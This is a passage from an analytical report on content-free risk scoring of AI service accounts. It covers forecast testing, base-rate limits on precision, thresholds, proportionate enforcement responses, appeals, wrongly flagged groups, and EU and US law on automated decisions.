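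The signals may also change meaning. An account with 30 parallel sessions is unusual on a consumer service but might be typical among business customers with sealed hardware, in which case a score trained on consumers would flag many of them. The provider can correct for this difference by comparing private accounts with ordinary accounts of the same size and type. It can't correct for motive, because the log doesn't record whether a customer chose privacy to protect patients or to hide stolen files. Moving a model can make it less accurate even between similar services, as the private-message study found with its two card-fraud forums.

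A provider could test the score on accounts that move from the readable service to the private one, by checking whether those it later connects to misuse already had high scores before they moved. This test leaves out accounts that started on the private service, and a careful operator would probably start there.

### A forecast test over 120 days

With usable labels from a readable service, the provider can run a proper forecast test. The main requirement is to keep information from the future out of the score. One reasonable timetable, counted from the day each account opened, is this:

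| Days | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | Records the signals that go into the score |
| End of day 30 | Fixes the score and sets aside accounts with known misuse |
| 31 to 120 | Observes the period in which misuse counts as an outcome |
| 121 to 180 | Waits for late discoveries, but adds no misuse that happened after day 120 |

The provider should date the outcome by the misuse, not the ban. If an account wrote malware on day 100 and the provider banned it on day 150, a day-30 forecast of misuse was right. If the account did all its damage in the first 20 days and the ban came on day 40, the score only detected misuse that had already happened. The Evolution forecasts had the same weakness. On the readable service, an investigator can usually find the first harmful request, so the provider can report results separately for accounts that were still clean on day 30.

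Some fields in a log change later, which can spoil the test without anyone noticing. A payment that went through on day 12 may show as "failed" in today's database because the card's owner disputed it on day 70, so the provider needs the record as it stood on day 30. It must also report how it handled accounts that disappeared. If an operator uses each account for only a week, none of them reaches day 30, so a test limited to accounts still in use that day leaves out one of the more obvious ways to avoid the score. The short-lived accounts need a separate test of a score based on sign-up details alone.

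The provider must keep linked accounts together when it divides the data into training and test sets. Suppose one operator runs 200 accounts from the same obscure email domain. If the provider randomly assigns 80 per cent of all accounts to training and 20 per cent to testing, about 160 of the operator's accounts will land in the training set and 40 in the test set. The model can memorise the domain and recognise the other 40, which doesn't show whether it could find a new operator. Since linking never finds every connection, the provider should also test on accounts opened later than the ones it trained on. If it trains on accounts opened from January to March, their outcomes are complete in late September, and it can test on accounts opened from October onwards. A provider with several years of stored logs can run this test on past data without waiting.

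Test results from old data may no longer apply, because providers and abusers keep changing their methods. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. A score trained before that change might keep penalising students and start-ups after most of the fraud had moved elsewhere.

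The provider also has to decide whether to measure recall by operator, by account or by volume. In the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described that month, MiniMax accounted for about 79 per cent of the exchanges. A score that caught only MiniMax would therefore have a recall of about 79 per cent by volume but 33 per cent by operator. Its recall by account would depend on how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to MiniMax, and Anthropic doesn't give that number. Recall by operator is the fairest test of whether the score finds new misusers, while recall by volume is closer to the amount of misuse it could prevent.

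Finally, the score has to beat a simple baseline. Boekhout and colleagues compared their network measures with plain activity counts and found the best of those counts hard to beat. For an AI service, the natural baseline is the number of tokens each account used in days 1 to 30, which should identify some later misusers on its own. The test is to rank the same accounts by tokens, flag as many as the score does, and see which list contains more of the later misusers.

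But ordinary business is also concentrated. The research firm Sacra reports that just over 11,900 customers brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, while about 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. Revenue isn't the same as tokens, but a ranking by volume would presumably begin with thousands of large companies. A score that includes volume could add nothing by finding the same misusers as a ranking by volume alone. To check for this, the provider can test whether the score still ranks later misusers above other accounts of similar size, such as those with 30,000 to 50,000 requests a month.

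Even a well-designed test will be imprecise if it contains few heavy misusers. If the test data includes 20 heavy misusers and the score flags 12 of them, the measured recall is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent.

### How the base rate limits precision

Recall tells the provider how many heavy misusers the score finds. For a customer who receives a flag, precision matters more, because it gives the chance that the flag is right. The two are connected by simple arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of accounts, *b* the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of accounts flagged. There are *bN* heavy misusers, of whom the score catches *rbN*, and it flags *fN* accounts in total. Precision is the number caught divided by the number flagged:

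precision = *rbN* / *fN* = *b* × *r* / *f*

Since lift is *r* / *f*, precision is also the base rate multiplied by the lift.

As an illustration, a service has one million accounts, 100 of which are heavy misusers, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A score about as good as the better forum measures has a recall of 60 per cent when it flags 20 per cent of accounts, a lift of 3. It flags 200,000 accounts to catch 60 heavy misusers, so its precision is 0.0001 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent, which means more than 3,300 wrong flags for every correct one.

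If the provider wants one flag in ten to be right and still wants to catch 60 misusers, it can flag only 600 accounts, or 0.06 per cent, which requires a lift of 1,000. The number of innocent accounts flagged has to fall from 199,940 to 540, a factor of 370.

A higher base rate makes the task much easier:

| Base rate | Heavy misusers per million accounts | Caught at 60% recall | Precision if 200,000 are flagged | Flags allowed for 10% precision | Lift needed |
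|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.03% | 600 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.3% | 6,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3% | 60,000 | 10 |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, about 97 of every 100 accounts flagged by the forum-like score are still false positives, but a lift of 10 seems achievable. A lift of 1,000 with 60 per cent recall seems much harder. The most concentrated group on Hackforums had a lift of just over 200, which would give a precision of about 2 per cent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and it contained only a fifth of the known key actors. General patterns of timing and volume are unlikely to do better than that. The score would need a much more specific signal, such as a payment card that a banned operator had used.

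Missing labels can make recall look too high and precision too low. Suppose a score flags 600 accounts, including 60 of the 100 known heavy misusers, so that measured recall is 60 per cent and measured precision is 10 per cent. If there were another 100 heavy misusers that nobody had discovered, and 10 of them were among the flagged accounts, true recall would be 35 per cent (70 of 200) and true precision nearly 12 per cent (70 of 600). The score would therefore miss far more heavy misusers than the test suggested, but wrongly flag slightly fewer customers.

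### What company figures say about the base rate

Ban counts are the largest of several figures published by AI companies that look like base rates. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is more than one ban for every four of the roughly 40 million customers in Sacra's figures. This ratio can't be the share of heavy misusers. The bans presumably include many free and throwaway accounts that never became customers, and Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside the bans.

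The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The count rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition) and then grew almost eightfold in the next six months. The company was growing very fast, and it may have become better at detection or faced more automated sign-ups.

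The definition may have changed too. In 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026, it has also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing, but the figures don't measure how much of the increase was misuse.

Bans are counted by account, but a forecast is more about operators. If Anthropic had banned the reseller network with 20,000 accounts every month for half a year and it had come back each time, a single operator would have added 120,000 bans to the count. Ban counts also leave out everyone the provider failed to catch.

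Appeals don't give the error rate either, because they are another selective label. A wrongly banned student may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and someone running a thousand automated accounts won't usually appeal each ban. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals but only 0.4 per cent of all bans. In the second half of 2024, it reversed bans in about 4 per cent of appeals.

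OpenAI's counts of enforcement actions have similar problems. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and the company files warnings under suspensions, so the suspension total would include people who had only received a warning. The letter also says that figures may not be comparable between services or periods.

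Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is about 1 for every 2,600 of the 2.1 million bans of all kinds in 2025, and about 1 for every 50,000 of 40 million customers. These comparisons are crude because the periods don't match, the 832 are only a subset of Anthropic's bans, and they may not all have been heavy misusers. Still, the ratios suggest that the people a provider most wants to find may be a tiny fraction of those it bans.

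Reports of child sexual abuse material are more numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching. But a single uploaded image is enough for a report, so these counts don't measure heavy use either. OpenAI's referrals to the police are far fewer, at 200. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't give a number of users or conversations to compare them with, or break them down by type of threat. OpenAI has promised a fuller safety report in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will include.

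Rule-breaking by Anthropic's customers is not rare when measured by revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for a public share sale, that customers whose use broke its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers spent between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

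But a share of revenue doesn't give a share of customers. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's large customers spent about $2.2 million each on average, and the small ones about $230. The number of rule-breakers would be about 760 to 1,060 if they were all average large customers and 7 to 10 million if they were all average small ones, so the base rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 4. The distillation campaigns suggest that a few operators account for much of the spending. However, those operators divided their use among thousands of accounts, and Anthropic singled out the campaigns partly because they were so large.

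The revenue figure also includes breaches of commercial terms, such as reselling access, so the share that involved serious harm must be smaller. It covers only customers Anthropic identified, and the company expects the estimate to change as its monitoring improves. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable assumption for heavy misusers, but these figures are also consistent with a rate ten times higher or lower.

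### Where to set the threshold

A score ranks accounts, and the provider has to decide how far down the list to go. It is tempting to lower the threshold for as long as overall precision looks acceptable, but this can hide a long tail of nearly worthless flags. In the example with 100 heavy misusers among a million accounts, the top of the list might look like this:

| Place on the list | Heavy misusers in this band | Precision in this band | Precision down to this point |
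|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 101 to 600 | 30 | 6% | 10% |
| 601 to 2,000 | 10 | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Whether to include another band depends on the precision in that band. Let *p* be the chance that a newly flagged account is a heavy misuser, *B* the harm that a correct flag prevents, and *C* the harm that a wrong flag does to an innocent customer. Flagging the account does more good than harm if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

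*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a correct flag prevents 50 times as much harm as a wrong one causes, the cut-off is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, so the provider should flag the first 600 accounts and stop. A provider that looked only at overall precision would wrongly continue past 600, because precision across the first 2,000 accounts is 3.5 per cent, which is above the cut-off. One score may need several thresholds because the value of *C* depends on what happens after a flag. A closer look at an invoice harms a customer much less than losing the service does.

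Staff time also limits the number of flags a team can handle. If each flag takes half an hour to check, 600 flags take 300 hours, which a small team can manage in a month. The 200,000 flags from the forum-like score would take 100,000 hours, more than 50 years of work for one person.

Scoring every month increases the number of customers affected. With 540 wrong flags a month, about 6,500 different customers would be wrongly flagged in a year if the errors were independent. More likely, many of the same customers would be flagged repeatedly, because a penetration-testing firm's activity looks much the same from month to month. This would affect fewer customers but be worse for each of them. A provider that clears such a firm should record the result so that the same pattern doesn't trigger another flag the next month.

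The threshold also has to work on the private service, where the provider doesn't know the base rate of heavy misuse. Suppose the score reaches 10 per cent precision on the readable service by catching 60 of 100 heavy misusers and wrongly flagging 540 of the 999,900 other accounts. If the private service also has a million accounts but only 10 heavy misusers, the same recall and error rate would give 6 correct flags and 540 wrong ones, a precision of about 1 per cent. With 1,000 heavy misusers, they would give 600 correct flags and about 540 wrong ones, a precision of 53 per cent. The provider would see about 1,140 flags in the second case and 546 in the first, but it couldn't take the larger number as proof of more misuse, because a higher error rate among private customers would also produce more flags. Where a flag can seriously hurt a customer, the provider should set the threshold using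 a low estimate of the base rate.

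## What a provider may do to an account on a score alone

A provider can respond to a high score in many ways short of closing the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists several responses to suspected hacking: blocking an answer, sending the prompt to a less capable model, and escalating the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. OpenAI takes these steps after its software has read the customer's prompts. A provider with only a content-free score can take the same steps, but it has weaker evidence, so it has to consider more carefully how a mistake would harm the customer.

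The more a wrong flag costs the customer, the more reliable the score has to be. The table applies that rule to each response, using ratios that are judgements, not findings:

| Response | What a wrong flag costs the customer | Wrong flags acceptable per correct one | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated checks | Some privacy, usually without any interruption | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Lower rate limit | Slower work, or failed requests in a company's product | 100 | 1% |
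| Request for identity documents | Anonymity; for people without the right papers, the account | 20 | 5% |
| Loss of the most capable models | Days of worse work, or none | 4 | 20% |
| Suspension | The service, and perhaps income that depends on it | 1 for every 9 correct | 90% |
| Police referral | An investigation, possibly an arrest | None | No score is enough |

In the earlier example of a million accounts, heavy misusers made up 30 per cent of the 100 highest-ranked accounts, 6 per cent of the next 500 and 0.7 per cent of the 1,400 after that. By these standards, the provider could run closer checks on all 2,000, ask the first 600 for documents and withdraw its strongest models from the first 100, but it couldn't suspend anyone. The forum-like score's precision of 0.03 per cent is too low to justify even the closer checks.

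Customers rarely notice closer checks, so the checks do them little harm, but this also means that nobody complains about a mistake. A lower rate limit is a nuisance to someone chatting with a model, but it can break a shop's customer service if the shop runs it through the API. The provider can reduce this harm by freezing the limit at the account's current level of use. This lets a business that sends 40,000 requests a month continue as before, but prevents an operator from carrying out a plan to send ten times as many.

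### Identity checks

Anthropic asks some customers to prove who they are when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital licences or student cards. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Persona, which also verifies ages for OpenAI, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

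An identity check takes most people a few minutes, but it permanently attaches a name and a face to an account that the customer may have wanted to keep anonymous. It is a bigger obstacle for an operator with many accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that when OpenAI introduced checks on organisations in 2025, it let each identity document verify only one organisation in 90 days. Someone posing as 200 organisations at once would therefore need 200 documents.

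An identity check doesn't show what an account has been doing, and it works partly by driving people away. Suppose 80 per cent of heavy misusers and 20 per cent of other customers would rather leave than comply. Of the 600 accounts in the example, 60 belong to heavy misusers, so the provider would lose 48 of those and 108 of the other 540. Most customers who refused would be innocent, so the provider shouldn't treat refusal as proof of misuse.

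### Losing the strongest models

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers in Codex, the company's coding tool, that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, adds that repeated flags can move all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user passes a trusted-access check or the restriction ends. This response is fairly gentle because the customer still gets answers and a notice explains the change.

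OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company withdraws API access to models it rates as high or critical risks for hacking. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests to those models return an error, apparently for seven days unless support restores access sooner. If a business gives each of its users an identifying code, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, it may cut off the whole organisation. The codes could also help a provider that scores accounts without reading prompts. If a reseller assigned them honestly, its customers would no longer have to share one score.

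Customers who expect false alarms can apply for approval in advance. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue makes some general models refuse fewer security tasks, and Red adds specialised hacking models. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, while organisations go through a separate process. The penetration-testing firm could explain its work when it applies, before a false alarm interrupts a job. The extortion group could apply through a front company, but it would have to pass a review, which is harder than avoiding a flag.

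OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as a critical risk. An approved organisation that wants to use it under zero data retention also has to set up Private Safety Processing, which reads prompts. OpenAI evidently wants more than an identity and a usage log for a model with that rating.

### Suspension and the police

A provider can sometimes justify a suspension from metadata when the account broke a rule about metadata. For example, staff can confirm that an account paid with a stolen card or gave a false company number, and suspend it for that reason. The score then only helped them choose which account to check. Without such a fact, even the highest-scoring accounts on the example list fall far short of 90 per cent.

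A score gives the police very little to investigate, because it doesn't identify a victim, a date or an act. Even conversations can leave the facts in dispute, as in the case of the Brazilian farmer. Instead of reporting a high-scoring account to the police, a provider could preserve its records for a limited time, in case investigators with their own evidence ask for them.

### Appealing against a pattern

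Suppose a provider restricts the penetration-testing firm because of its night-time traffic, parallel sessions and tool calls. If the provider had objected to a particular prompt, the firm could have produced the client's contract for that job. It can't easily contest a restriction based on traffic patterns, because its traffic does look like the extortion group's. The provider also has a good reason not to explain the score in detail, since operators would use the explanation to avoid scoring high.

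OpenAI already tells people who fail Daybreak verification that its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing Persona's check and still failing to get access. Support replied that it couldn't escalate the case, although Anthropic's equivalent programme had verified the researcher immediately. That is one person's account, but OpenAI has itself admitted a technical fault in its verification process. After correcting the fault, it removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised, and told the users to apply again without promising to restore access.

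Prompts are usually the most persuasive evidence in an appeal, so a customer who appeals may have to give up the privacy it paid for. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer has stored copies of what triggered an alert. A score doesn't point to any particular exchange, so the customer has to decide what to show. If the firm hands over 500 of its 41,200 monthly requests, the provider sees about 1.2 per cent of them, all selected by the firm.

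A random sample would be fairer. Sealed software could in principle give the customer a signed receipt for each exchange. The provider could then pick 50 exchanges at random and use the receipts to check that nobody had altered them. The customer would reveal only those 50 requests. If 5 per cent of all requests were harmful, the sample would include at least one of them 92 per cent of the time.

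A hospital might not be able to reveal even 50 without exposing patients. Customers with the best reasons to buy a private service are therefore often the least able to clear themselves by disclosing how they use it. A provider should accept other evidence from them, such as a contract with the names removed, or a report from an outside auditor who has read the sample under a duty of confidentiality.

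### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who use a VPN or another privacy network are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. Even if half of heavy misusers used a VPN, compared with 5 per cent of other customers, about 999 of every 1,000 VPN users would be innocent at a base rate of 1 heavy misuser in 10,000 customers. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, another forum thread, a VPN user describes receiving a notice of suspicious activity and being restricted to a smaller model. The notice suggested that somebody else was using the account. The user turned off the VPN and followed the instructions, but the restriction remained.

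Security researchers risk being wrongly flagged because their ordinary work resembles an attack. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it acknowledged this in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and it still warns that it may flag legitimate research. Vaughan found dozens of complaints from Codex users about false alarms. People who share a connection or a payment card face a different risk, because account linking can attribute another person's conduct to them.

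A researcher in a country where Daybreak isn't available can't get the approval that would reduce false alarms. Biometric Update also reports that OpenAI said it would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea that it believed were using its technology for surveillance and influence operations. A score trained on removals like these could be higher for anyone who connects from the same places.

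The evidence for all these groups is mainly anecdotes and company warnings. No AI provider appears to have published its rate of wrong flags by country, VPN use or profession. OpenAI said it expected its Codex safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic, but the share affected within one group could still be large. If 0.1 per cent of all accounts were wrongly flagged, and all of them belonged to security researchers, who made up 0.5 per cent of customers, then a fifth of the researchers' accounts would be wrongly flagged. A provider could measure the rate for each group on a service whose prompts it can read, where reviewers can check whether flagged accounts did anything wrong.

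### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

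The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

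Article 22 can apply to an AI provider that scores its own customers even without this ruling. If the provider's software automatically suspends a high-scoring account, the provider has plainly made an automated decision, and the remaining question is whether the effect on the customer is significant enough. A court would have to decide, but suspending a freelancer's access to their main tool may well qualify, while an extra check surely doesn't.

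The ruling matters more where a second party relies on the score. If one AI company sent its scores to another, which then rejected nearly everyone with a high score, the facts would closely resemble those in SCHUFA. The reasoning might also extend to a provider whose own staff approve suspension for almost every high-scoring account. This is less certain, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection that arises when the scorer and the decision-maker are separate companies.

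Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the customer doesn't have to object first. It allows them in three cases: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. A provider that could have an employee check each case would struggle to show that full automation was necessary. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service, but only as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions.

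Where the contract or consent exception applies, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. On a private service, these rights could be of little use, because a reviewer who can see only the score and the log has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

German law, as the judgment quotes it, defined scoring as using a probability of someone's future behaviour to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract with them. That definition also fits a risk score for AI accounts. The law required a recognised statistical method and data that were demonstrably relevant. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR.

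Only individuals have these rights, so the penetration-testing firm can't invoke Article 22 for a score that concerns only the company. A self-employed tester probably could.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed replacing the current rule, which the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) calls a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text from the member states dropped that proposal. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament's position in February. The existing article applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a new law.

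### Predicting crime under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence. A content-free risk score for an individual counts as profiling under the GDPR's definition, which the Act adopts, because it uses personal data to predict behaviour. Whether the ban covers the score therefore depends mainly on who uses it and why.

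The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to private companies mainly when they exercise public powers, act for the police, or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. A company that profiles customers for its ordinary business, for safety or to protect its finances falls outside the ban if it does not aim to predict a specific criminal offence. The Commission says any connection with crime must be "purely accidental and secondary".

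A score that predicts whether an account will break a service's rules probably meets that condition, even though many of the rules cover things that are also crimes. A score that the provider built specifically to predict who will write ransomware is harder to defend, because its whole purpose is to predict a crime. If the police asked for those scores, the case would resemble one of the Commission's examples of a possible violation, in which a company analyses data for the police to predict who will traffic people. The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a victim's report that leads to a particular account.

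The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring. The guidelines accept fraud checks that use transactions and service metadata, and they let platforms profile users for safety, as long as the treatment is proportionate to what the user did. That condition is hard to apply to a forecast, because the user may not have done anything yet.

These guidelines don't bind the courts, which have had little chance to test them. The ban has applied since February 2025, but about a year later, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of any of the Act's prohibitions. Like the GDPR, the ban generally protects people rather than companies, although according to the guidelines, it may cover a sole trader.

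### American law

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a provider's contract largely determines when it may limit or close an account. The Stored Communications Act is more relevant to referrals, because it restricts what companies that carry or store the public's communications may voluntarily give the government, including records that contain no message text. One exception applies in an emergency, when the company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. A score that predicts heavy misuse next month would rarely meet that test. The Act places far fewer limits on giving records without message text to other private companies, so it would do little to stop AI providers from pooling their scores. It is unclear how far the Act covers AI services.

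### Is a score without reading still surveillance?

Defenders of metadata scoring compare it with the alternatives. *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online Communications* (Schwieter, 2025) describes metadata analysis as less invasive than encryption backdoors or scanning messages on a user's device, and often better at balancing safety with privacy. Pfefferkorn argues that officials who want access to encrypted messages overlook methods that don't require that access. A provider with a usable score has a better answer to a government that wants it to open its sealed machines.

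The objection to scoring is that it requires monitoring every account. A provider can run a classifier on a prompt and discard the prompt if nothing is found, but a forecast needs a history of each account. If 1 in 10,000 accounts goes on to heavy misuse, nearly all those histories belong to innocent people. Months of request times can show when someone sleeps, which days they keep free for religion, and roughly when they lost a job. Governments already ask OpenAI for non-content data far more often than for content.

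Calling the data "only metadata" doesn't settle what a provider may do to an account. Pfefferkorn notes that the same data can count as content or metadata depending on the context, and treats a picture in a message as content but a user's avatar as metadata. Packet sizes are similarly hard to classify.

Much of the dispute is about what the provider collects and how long it keeps it. The objection is strong against a score that needs a new log of every packet, but weak against one built from invoices and monthly totals, which the provider needs anyway for billing. Schwieter, who favours metadata analysis, also recommends storing as little metadata as possible. To run the forecast test described earlier, a provider needs each account's signals for about six months. After that, it could delete the detailed history of any account with no confirmed misuse and keep only records of the cards and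 devices of operators it has banned.
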